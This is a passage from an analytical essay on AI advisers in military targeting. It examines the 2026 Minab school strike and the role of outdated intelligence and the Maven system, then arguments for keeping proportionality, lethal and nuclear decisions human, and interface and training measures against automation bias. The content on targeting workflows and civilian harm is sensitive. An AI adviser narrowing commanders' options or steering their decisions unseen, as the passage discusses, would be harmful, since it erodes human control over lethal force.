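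Failing to consult an AI might one day also count as unreasonable. Under the law, an army doesn't have to buy the best technology, but it is expected to use what it has when that is practical. A headquarters with a reliable tool for spotting changes in satellite images would need a good reason not to use it to check a target identified long ago. No court seems to have decided such a case, so this is a prediction about how the standard will develop.

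### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during a school day. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two American Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds, though Iranian accounts mention three. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force.

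There is no final count of the dead. Iranian state media put the total at 168, most of them children, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The city's prosecutor later put it at 156, including 120 pupils, according to the Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*. He counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils, although many accounts call it a girls' school. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), a newsletter article, mentions an independent count of 157 dead, including 123 children.

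Some higher figures are less reliable. Iranian authorities told the New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites state media as saying that 168 children and 14 teachers died, but 168 is probably the total number of deaths. The US government had not confirmed any toll when Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) appeared in March. A journalist quoted in that article doubted the Iranian numbers and said that the school served the children of personnel in the Guard's navy. Even if it did, those children were civilians.

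#### What official bodies have found

The fullest official findings come from a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. In September 2026, it found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the strike and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the mission called the school a clearly identifiable civilian building and found no evidence of military use. The mission also concluded that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. Gulf News adds that the mission thought the school was the intended point of impact, so the missiles probably hit the target their planners had chosen.

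"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the report isn't binding. Its finding concerns the United States as a whole and doesn't identify which officer was aware of the risk. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, mainly by attacking the Human Rights Council. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. Even if he is right, the finding of recklessness could still stand, because recklessness doesn't require intent to attack the school.

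American officials have said very little on the record. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command, which ran the operation, would lead an investigation. In May, Shalev reports, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, but this falls short of accepting responsibility.

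#### What anonymous sources say

Almost everything known about how the mistake happened comes from anonymous sources. The sources agree that the intelligence was old. According to Human Rights Watch, the New York Times reported in March that Central Command officers had created the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Anyone can check part of this in commercial satellite images, which show that walls and a separate entrance had divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

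Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some intelligence analysts had spotted the changes, and the newspaper cites an earlier Bloomberg report that one of them logged remarks about the site as early as 2019. The analyst's note went into a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The site kept its old classification and entered Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

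Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated general warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab. The sources said the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained such alerts.

Other safeguards had weakened. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that nobody from any such team reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and it isn't clear that one would have caught the error. The administration had also demanded an overwhelming first day of strikes, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time to finalise the list.

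#### Was AI to blame?

In March, Albergotti reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that human analysts had missed both changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. Former officials told him the compound had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades. He wrote that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because an internet search could have revealed the school. Image-comparison software could also have helped, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for it.

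Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

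These accounts are compatible. Some people could have made the original mistake, and others could have missed it because they thought software was checking for such mistakes. Nothing reported so far suggests that an AI invented the target or misread an image of the school. But Maven cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and staff might have noticed the school during those hours. AI may therefore have contributed to the strike without making an error itself.

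The UN mission said that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the anonymous accounts describe a fixed facility with an out-of-date label. Both could be true, but recent intelligence about a person would have given planners a fresh reason to look at the building, making their failure to check harder to excuse.

### An unpublished report

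Officials said in September that the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for several months. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay its release until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. The report does not appear to have been published by early December.

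Members of both houses of Congress have tried to force the release of the investigation's final report. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand it over within 30 days of the investigation's completion, so the Pentagon could postpone the deadline by continuing to call the investigation unfinished.

In November, an Iranian vice-president said that Tehran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an Iranian broadcast. Any suit against the United States itself will probably fail. American law still bars claims over combat, and the International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that states are immune in each other's courts for what their forces do in an armed conflict, even when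 the violations are grave. Iran is also considering the International Criminal Court, which neither country has joined. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction, but that might expose its own officials to prosecution, since the same UN mission accused them of crimes against humanity.

### Who could have known what?

The table separates what people at each step could have known from the records that would show what they did know.

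| Step | What people could have known | Basis | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the database | The school had been separate from the base since about 2017 | Satellite images | Dates of each entry and review |
| Logging the changes in 2019 | The site had changed | Anonymous officials | The note, and a list of who could open it |
| Preparing targets | The intelligence was old, and alerts said to re-verify it | Anonymous sources | The alerts displayed, and who dismissed them |
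| Reviewing the target | Unclear; no civilian-harm specialist took part | Anonymous officials | What the lawyers and other reviewers saw |
| Approving the strike | Unclear | None public | The briefing, and how long the approval took |
| Launching the missiles | Perhaps only the coordinates | Inference | The launch order |
| Setting the pace and staffing | There would be less time and fewer reviewers | Mostly anonymous officials | Any advice to leaders about the risks |

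The reported alerts matter most in judging how serious the wrongdoing was. If someone saw a warning that this entry was years old and dismissed it to save time, that person knew about the risk and may have been reckless. If nobody saw a warning, and the staff assumed that Maven would have raised one, they were probably negligent. We would then also want to know who let them believe that. A trainer may have told them so, or they may have inferred it from a screen that looked thorough.

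Palantir's reply about its responsibilities doesn't settle what the company should have done if it knew that users misunderstood the product. A contract can't settle that either, though it can make the government responsible for the data. Former senior officers who now work for Palantir help keep Maven running at Central Command's headquarters, so somebody at the company could have noticed the misunderstanding, though there are no reports that anyone did.

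The analyst who wrote the 2019 note seems the least blameworthy person in the chain, and probably did not know that it would never reach the people choosing targets. The launch crew also had little chance to discover the error. Senior officials demanded 1,000 targets in a day while cutting the staff who looked for civilians. They knew nothing about this school, but they could have foreseen that fewer people with less time would miss something. Their decisions resemble Smith's benighting acts, because they made it more likely that others would act in ignorance.

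Analysts probably could have checked the sites. If recent images were already on file and comparing each one with its database entry took ten minutes, 20 people could have checked 1,000 sites in a little over eight hours. The real list may have been longer and the staff busier, and The New Arab reports that analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. But the school was a fixed building that had been visible from space for years, so they could have updated its entry before the last days of February.

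A log of who clicked "approve" would be the easiest record to produce and the most misleading to rely on alone, because it would direct attention to the last person in the chain. Investigators would also need the test results users had seen, the training they had received, the orders that set the pace, and a copy of Maven exactly as it was on 28 February. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, so running the school's file through today's version might produce a warning that nobody at Central Command saw.

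## Are there judgements that should stay human however well the AI performs?

Most of the worries about AI advisers so far have been about mistakes. Suppose the mistakes became rare, and officers knew that the adviser recognised vehicles, read reports and predicted the effects of a strike better than any of them could. Some writers think people should still make certain judgements themselves. Most of their arguments began as objections to autonomous weapons, so we also have to ask which ones still apply when a person makes the final decision.

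### Weighing lives against military advantage

This time the vehicle by the road really is a launcher, but it is parked beside an apartment building, and the missile would probably kill four people inside. The law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This is the rule of proportionality, and one argument for leaving it to people goes as follows:

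1. Whether four deaths are excessive depends on how much they count against destroying a launcher, and there is no agreed scale for comparing the two.
2. Without an agreed scale, no test can show that an AI judges proportionality better than an officer does.
3. An army should hand over a judgement about people's lives only to something it can show to be better.
4. So officers should keep this judgement.

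The best reply is that officers have no agreed scale for weighing civilian harm against military advantage either. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN tribunal thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the two the same relative values. If one commander accepts four civilian deaths to destroy a launcher and the next accepts none, whether the people in the building live depends on who is on shift. An AI that applied the same weights everywhere would at least remove that inconsistency.

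But consistency is only worth having if the weights are acceptable. An AI that always accepted twenty deaths for a fuel truck would be consistent, so somebody still has to choose the weights and defend them.

But the argument doesn't show that the officer on shift must choose them again for each strike. A government could set limits in advance. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes that they expected to kill more than about 30 civilians. The number determined who had to make the judgement but didn't settle whether to strike. That seems wise, because the value of destroying a launcher depends on what the army plans to do tomorrow, which nobody could have known when they set the number.

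### Does it matter who decides on a death?

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, survey several arguments that killing by algorithm violates human dignity. One version is roughly this:

1. To kill people without grasping that they have lives of their own is to treat them as objects.
2. It is wrong to treat anyone as an object, even an enemy soldier.
3. An AI cannot grasp what a death means.
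4. So the decision to kill must come from a person who can.

The people in the apartment building would probably care more about whether a missile hits it than about whether a human made the decision. Suppose officers using their own judgement would wrongly hit ten homes in a campaign, but only four if they always followed the AI. It would be hard to justify the other six strikes to the families in those homes on the grounds that a human had taken their deaths seriously.

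Human decisions often lack this understanding too. Artillery crews have long fired at map coordinates without picturing anyone there. Heller (2023), a law professor who criticises such arguments, says that anyone who credits soldiers with compassion must also count the times they intentionally kill civilians (quoted in Shany and Shereshevsky).

The argument that an AI makes fewer mistakes is less convincing when the targets are enemy soldiers, because accuracy protects people whom the army had no right to attack. The crew of an enemy launcher gain nothing from an AI that never misses a launcher. So if dignity gives anyone a claim to a human decision, the crew's claim is the hardest to answer.

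An army with an AI adviser may not have to choose between accuracy and dignity. Requiring a person's approval as well as the AI's recommendation puts nobody near the target at greater risk, because a veto can only prevent strikes. The added risk falls on the army's own side, when someone vetoes a strike on a launcher that later fires. But the dignity argument also requires that the person approving the strike have a real chance to consider who will die. The twenty-second checks that officers described in the Lavender allegations would not allow that, even if every name on the list had been correct.

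### Can a commander borrow moral reasons?

A third argument is about the decision-maker's conscience:

1. A decision to kill is acceptable only if whoever makes it can act for moral reasons and bear the guilt if it is wrong.
2. An AI can do neither.
3. So an AI must not make the decision.

Robert Sparrow defends something like the second premise in Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast. He says computers will not be "wracked by regret", stand trial for war crimes or explain to a grieving relative why a son has come home in a body bag.

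An AI adviser may not need a conscience if the commander has one and uses the AI only for facts. Maps have no conscience either, and nobody objects to using them. If the AI tells him that four people are in the building, he can still have his own reason for the strike, for example that the launcher would probably kill forty people tomorrow. But if he also relies on the AI to judge that four deaths are acceptable, he may not have weighed those deaths at all.

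The philosopher Alison Hills has argued that someone who accepts a moral view on another person's word can know the right answer without understanding why it is right. A commander who defers to his lawyer may also lack that understanding, but the lawyer can understand the decision and answer for her part in it. A commander who follows an AI's advice to strike can check his own understanding by asking whether he could defend the strike to a victim's sister without mentioning that the AI recommended it. If he couldn't, he lacked a moral reason of his own for the strike, as well as leaving a responsibility gap.

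### Lawful targets that nobody has to attack

While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell saw him as a "fellow-creature" and didn't feel like shooting.

Shany and Shereshevsky take this story from the philosopher Michael Walzer and use it to illustrate that the law of armed conflict allows soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not require them to. A soldier can hold fire out of compassion, or on a whim, and both he and his enemy know this. Shany and Shereshevsky think this freedom is part of human dignity and that autonomous weapons remove it. They accept that if such weapons greatly reduced suffering, that benefit might outweigh the objection.

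They also say the objection does not directly apply to AI advisers, because the operator can still refuse. In a blog post for Oxford's AI ethics institute, Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that even a constrained choice could be enough. That seems too quick. Orwell held fire partly because he saw the trousers. An analyst given a label and coordinates has the same right to refuse, but she may never see the detail that would have made her want to.

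A separate argument, about the number of targets, does apply to advisers:

1. The law lets an army attack every lawful target, but leaves it free to attack far fewer.
2. The slow work of finding targets has helped to keep armies well below that limit.
3. AI advisers make this work much faster.
4. So unless somebody decides to hold back, destruction can approach the legal limit without a single unlawful strike.

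Shany and Shereshevsky call the legal limit a "ceiling" and the harm that armies actually do a "floor". Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI that finds 50 in a day, which would be 18,250 in a year. Suppose the army attacked them all, each strike killed one civilian on average, and each was proportionate on its own. The yearly toll would rise from 100 civilians to more than 18,000, and nobody would have broken the rule. (The death rate is illustrative.)

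The actual outcome would probably be less extreme, because shortages of aircraft and munitions would still limit strikes. The ten-thousandth target is also usually worth less than the tenth, so a commander who applies the proportionality rule carefully should accept fewer civilian deaths to strike it. But that requires reassessing each target's value as the list grows, and a fast process leaves little time to do so.

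As a remedy, Shereshevsky discusses a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes that rely on these systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or permit such strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that "high value" is hard to define and that the enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. A threshold would also fail to limit the total harm from many smaller strikes. If it were five deaths, 10,000 strikes that each killed two people would all fall below it.

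Shereshevsky stresses that the argument is theoretical. He leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without these systems, or would attack as widely as human capacity allowed. There is some historical reason to doubt that they would destroy much less, since Allied air forces burned down much of Hamburg and Tokyo without any software to find targets. An army determined to destroy may bomb whole districts if it has few precise targets.

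If the argument is right, people need to judge for themselves how much destruction is enough. An AI adviser could correctly identify 18,250 lawful targets without anyone asking whether the army needed to attack all of them.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

Keeping a judgement human may take more than leaving the final decision to a person. The defence analyst Paul Scharre compares a good human-machine team to a centaur, which has a human head and torso on a horse's body. *Conscientious Centaurs* quotes him as saying that such a team can have the precision of automation without sacrificing the "robustness and flexibility of human intelligence". One of his examples is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. It can fire without human supervision, but a person must authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

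In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect many teams to look more like the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. Software is already better at choosing and ranking some targets than robots are at loading a gun or clearing a building. Machines will therefore tend to take over the thinking and leave the physical work to people. This has already happened in Amazon's warehouses, where software tells workers what to fetch and where to find it.

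An army could end up with minotaur teams without deciding to put a machine in charge. Sparrow and Henschke argue that once an AI is good enough, soldiers who prefer their own judgement endanger everyone around them. Its advice will then come to have "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". They suspect that Scharre's gun system is already a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to contradict it.

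That suspicion relies on automation bias, and experiments on soldiers give it only mixed support. But their main argument doesn't depend on that bias. If the adviser is better than every officer, a sensible officer will usually follow its advice, so the better it gets, the less his right to refuse will affect what happens.

In minotaur teams, the machine also has power over the army's own soldiers, which raises an ethical problem that the other arguments leave out. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could respect soldiers in this way. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, people are unfree when they live under arbitrary power. A machine's power over soldiers may seem arbitrary because the machine can't take part in giving and asking for reasons.

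Sparrow and Henschke reply that human generals also use soldiers for larger purposes, and that soldiers consent to this when they enlist. This reply works fairly well for volunteers, but conscripts never consented. Volunteers might also reasonably say that they agreed to obey officers, not software. Against this, Sparrow and Henschke give weight to the prospect that minotaur teams will win battles and save friendly lives.

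### When does advice become command?

In an essay for the European Leadership Network, James Johnson warns of an "AI commander" problem. He argues that if armed forces automate the steps from observing a situation to deciding what to do, AI will in effect become a strategic actor in war, even if nobody intends it and human officers formally remain in command.

How an army treats officers who refuse an AI's advice is the better evidence of whether that advice has become an order in practice. Counting refusals won't show this, because if the AI is right 99 times in 100, a careful officer should nearly always agree with it. An army can punish a soldier for disobeying an order, but it isn't supposed to punish him for declining advice. If an officer who wrongly follows the AI keeps his job, while one who wrongly overrules it loses his, the advice works like an order.

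A commander can also lose control of a decision when software chooses which options he sees. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that a system with this power can steer people's reasoning without their noticing. Suppose software generates 300 plans for dealing with the launcher and shows the commander the three that are quickest and use the least fuel. He can choose any of them, but all three are immediate strikes, because the ranking has already excluded waiting until the apartment building is empty.

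Stanford FSI adds that oversight may be illusory if the person relies on the same inputs as the machine. A commander therefore still commands if he sets the aim, can find out which options the AI discarded, has other sources of information and can refuse without ruining his career. He might meet all these conditions while the soldiers below him do not. Sparrow and Henschke point out that a team can look like a centaur (a human directing machines) at one level and a minotaur (a machine directing humans) at another, for example when a human officer commands an AI squad leader that directs the troops.

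### What would better technology change?

Scharre argues for human leadership largely because AI still struggles with unexpected situations and moral dilemmas. Johnson's claim that machines cannot reliably support human command also depends largely on present limits. If an adviser surpassed every officer, these reasons would disappear. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller agrees that companies with a financial interest promote many of the optimistic predictions about autonomous weapons. But he thinks "stubborn techno-pessimism" is no easier to defend than blind optimism, which is a good reason not to base a permanent limit on what machines can't do yet.

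Making the AI more accurate would not give people an agreed scale for comparing deaths with military advantage. The arguments about dignity and guilt depend on whether a machine could ever understand a death or act for moral reasons, and how well it recognises launchers is no evidence either way.

The argument about the number of targets gets stronger as the technology improves, because a faster and more accurate adviser finds more lawful targets. Programmers could try to build restraint into the software. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their case would be weaker against a weapon that sometimes held fire as people do, but they warn that imitating people could also reproduce fear, revenge and hatred.

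### Triage of the wounded

Take again the medic with two casualties and enough blood for one. Suppose an AI can predict the patients' chances of survival better than any doctor. (The figures are illustrative.)

| | Survival without blood | Survival with blood |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 5% | 45% |
| Patient B | 50% | 95% |

Giving the blood to B saves slightly more lives on average, 1.00 against 0.95, but A is worse off and has no real chance without it. The AI can supply all four percentages, but the medic can't work out from them whether 0.05 of a life on average matters more than A's claim to a chance. The argument from the lack of an agreed scale therefore applies to triage as well as to strikes.

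People could still settle the question in advance and let software apply their answer. Since 2002, the United States has ranked most adults waiting for a liver transplant partly by a formula that predicts who will die soonest without one. Doctors and officials debated the formula openly, and doctors can request exceptions. Armies could set rules for allocating blood in a similar way. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another, so the software could not lawfully put the army's own soldiers first.

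The other arguments have less force here. Both patients want to live, and most patients would probably accept a machine's ranking if it improved their chances, though they might also want a person beside them. The restraint argument doesn't apply, because treating more of the wounded is simply good. It therefore seems reasonable to rely heavily on an excellent adviser for triage, provided people choose the priorities and the medic can depart from them when he sees something the software has missed.

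### Advice in a nuclear crisis

Suppose an AI adviser tells a president that an enemy is 95 percent likely to launch nuclear missiles within the hour, and recommends striking first. It is hard to see how anyone could know that the AI is better than a human adviser at this judgement. Testers can compare an AI with officers on thousands of vehicles, but no two countries have ever fought a nuclear war with each other, so there is no record to score the forecast against, and faster computers won't create one.

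The president would also need to be almost certain that an attack was under way. If wrongly starting a nuclear war is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly waiting, the president should strike only if the probability of an attack exceeds 99.9 percent. By the calculation used earlier for rare errors, testers would need about 3,000 independent cases without a false alarm even to show that the AI raised them less than once in 1,000 cases. The president can act on advice against launching with much less trust in the AI. If it reports that a warning may come from a faulty sensor, the president can have someone check the sensor.

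In 1983, a Soviet computer system warned the officer Stanislav Petrov that five American missiles were on their way. He correctly reported a false alarm. This is good evidence for human checks on unreliable machines, but weaker evidence that the check must always be human. Petrov reasoned partly that a real attack would probably involve far more missiles, and a better machine might make the same inference. But he later said he had been far from certain, and his freedom to doubt the warning without proof is close to what Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect.

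In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Johnson's essay for the European Leadership Network, a fictional war over Taiwan illustrates how little such control might mean. Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers attack an American carrier group. The Pentagon then authorises a bomber strike on a Chinese naval base, and China eventually detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii.

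The scenario is invented and starts with autonomous weapons rather than advice. But an AI adviser that selected the reports and options a president saw could narrow his choices in much the same way. He would still formally control the decision even if he learned of an attack only from that adviser, had a few minutes to respond and saw only launch plans on the screen.

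## How can teams be designed and trained so that trust follows performance?

Armed forces can influence how an analyst uses an AI's advice by changing what her screen shows, how she trains and how her team divides the work. A good change helps her tell right advice from wrong, rather than just making her more or less willing to accept it. Most experiments on these changes took place in hospitals, simulators or online, so how well they would work in a targeting cell is partly guesswork.

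### Answering before the AI does

The software can hide its label until the analyst has recorded her own judgement. She looks at the vehicle by the road, types "probably a crane", and only then sees the yellow outline. If the AI agrees with her, that is stronger evidence than if she had seen its label first, because it didn't influence her judgement. Her unit also learns how accurate she is without help.

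*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs online with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an army that chooses software by user satisfaction may end up without this safeguard.

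Answering before seeing the AI's advice can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. A disagreement between a person and an AI of similar accuracy is mainly a warning to look again, so the software could automatically send every disputed case to a colleague.

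### Sources, tested confidence and explanations

An AI adviser can list the reports and images it used, with their dates. It can also show how often it has been right in similar cases, which is more useful than the model's own confidence estimate. Suppose the screen shows that 42 of the last 60 "launcher" labels under tree cover were correct. The analyst can see that the rate is 70 percent and that it is based on only 60 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57 to 81 percent. The figure becomes misleading if the enemy starts using decoys, or if "similar cases" includes vehicles photographed in another country.

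Explanations have a mixed record. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Some of the AI models in the study were deliberately biased. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

| Help the clinicians received | Change in accuracy (baseline 73.0%) |
|---|---|
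| Sound AI | +2.9 points |
| Sound AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind each diagnosis, so they should have exposed the biased models. They made no clear difference.

In other experiments, explanations increased misplaced trust. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so their results are especially relevant to a human-level adviser.

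Wood (2026) suggests in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people may sometimes trust a system more if it gives no explanations, because they then know they have to judge for themselves. Sources the analyst can open and check would probably serve her best.

### A reason for yes as well as no

If refusing a recommendation requires a written reason and accepting it takes one click, a tired analyst will tend to accept it. Requiring a reason for both removes that difference. The reason for accepting should name some evidence besides the AI's label, such as a launch rail visible in the 06:40 image.

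The evidence for requiring written reasons is indirect. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The study did not test written reasons, which can easily become a formality. Analysts may soon start pasting "confirmed visually" into every box or asking a language model to fill it in, so a supervisor would have to check a sample of the reasons against the images.

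### Planted errors and practice on failures

Airport security software sometimes adds a fake weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether she caught it. A targeting cell could plant wrong recommendations in the same way.

This measures vigilance and may also improve it, because people overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

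Planted errors also help a unit estimate how many real errors it misses. Suppose an analyst catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70 percent, and finds 7 real ones in the same period. If the real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were probably about 10, of which she missed 3. But with only 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be from 46 to 88 percent. The estimate will also be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Frequent planted errors may make her reject good advice. Somebody also has to remove each fake target before it can reach a weapon, so planting errors is much safer in exercises than in live operations.

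Training can show people how the system fails before they depend on it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. But this training might not stop people from following wrong advice. Feedback on real cases probably helps too, where analysts can get it.

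The second of the 2003 Patriot accidents shows what such training should cover. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, the Army had put launchers on standby after the first accident so that a person would have to act before they could fire. An officer then ordered launchers to ready status to prepare them, which automatically triggered an engagement. He either did not know that it would or forgot under pressure. Rehearsing that exact sequence would have taught him more than a general warning about trusting machines.

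### Second reviewers, dissenters and caps

Having two people review the same AI output is a weak check on it. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated advice and to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

A second reviewer should therefore see the evidence without the AI's output or the first analyst's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), very experienced radiologists classified about 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80 and 20 percent. A reviewer who never sees the suggestion can't be misled by it, although the same trees in the image may still mislead her.

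Blind review doubles the work if it covers every case, but a team can review only a sample. American laboratories that screen for cervical cancer must re-examine at least 10 percent of the cases that the first reader found negative, choosing some at random and some from high-risk patients. A targeting cell could likewise review a random tenth of its targets and every target near civilians.

Commanders can also assign somebody to argue that the vehicle is not a launcher. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than people assigned to disagree. The group knows that an assigned dissenter may not believe his own argument. He will probably be more useful if he has something concrete to find, such as a report that the AI left out.

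A cap on the number of recommendations each reviewer handles protects the time these checks need. The same American laboratory rules let one person screen at most 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours, which allows nearly five minutes a slide. At five minutes per target, a cell of 20 people could review 340 targets, about a day's strikes in the Iran campaign, in 85 minutes. Reviewing 5,000 would take them almost 21 hours. Cells review more targets than they strike, but on these figures a cap would limit the highest rates claimed for Maven much more than the actual pace of the war. Commanders will want to lift the cap on the busiest days, when reviewers need it most.

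### Can five seconds secure a judgement?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. The proposal doesn't cover AI advisers, but a minimum decision time might protect an analyst's judgement too.

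According to the group, people can't form even a minimal picture of a situation in under about three seconds, and they gain little after about seven. One of its sources is the driving study *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), in which 34 people watched traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then placed the cars on a plan of the road. Their placements stopped improving with clips of 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20. Remembering where vehicles are is also a different task from identifying one of them as a launcher.

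In five seconds, the analyst might notice that the "launcher" is plainly a bus, but she couldn't check the date of the map or compare the location with the no-strike list. The 20-second approvals alleged in the Lavender case would also have met the rule, since they lasted four times as long as it requires. The group itself says that time is necessary but not enough, and that operators also need training, a suitable interface and a command culture that expects them to scrutinise the machine.

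The better argument for a legal minimum is that it makes a human decision the default, so anyone who wants to remove the human decision must justify it. For AI advisers, a list of required checks would be more useful than a required number of seconds, because the time needed depends on the target.

### Handlers, directives and earlier decisions

Three proposals go beyond particular safeguards and redefine the human role.

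Wood suggests treating the people who work with military AI as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A handler would take part in the system's training, try to trick or break it, decide when to use it and help review its mistakes. In Wood's view, handlers need to know the system well enough to sense when it is likely to go wrong, but they don't need to know how it works inside. Wood also holds them responsible for what it does.

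Trying to break the system is excellent practice, but familiarity is a less reliable guide. Wood concedes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, yet aren't always as good at predicting them. That is a serious problem if trust is supposed to follow performance. A software update can also change an AI overnight, so that the handler's experience with it no longer applies. And unlike a dog, a networked AI can repeat one mistake across many units.

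Handlers may also become attached to their machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following a platoon sergeant. The soldiers could easily conclude that it has bonded with him, but it follows him because a quirk in its programming favours familiar data. Wood presents the handler model as a sketch, and no one seems to have tested it directly. Maven has more than 100,000 users, so the practical version is probably to have a few handlers in each headquarters test every update before their colleagues rely on it.

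The second proposal has commanders make their decision earlier. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would first work through the system's decisions in simulation, slowed to a human pace, and then specify what it may do. Hepworth and colleagues use the same name for a somewhat different idea that builds on *mission command*, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a task and leaves subordinates to decide how to do it.

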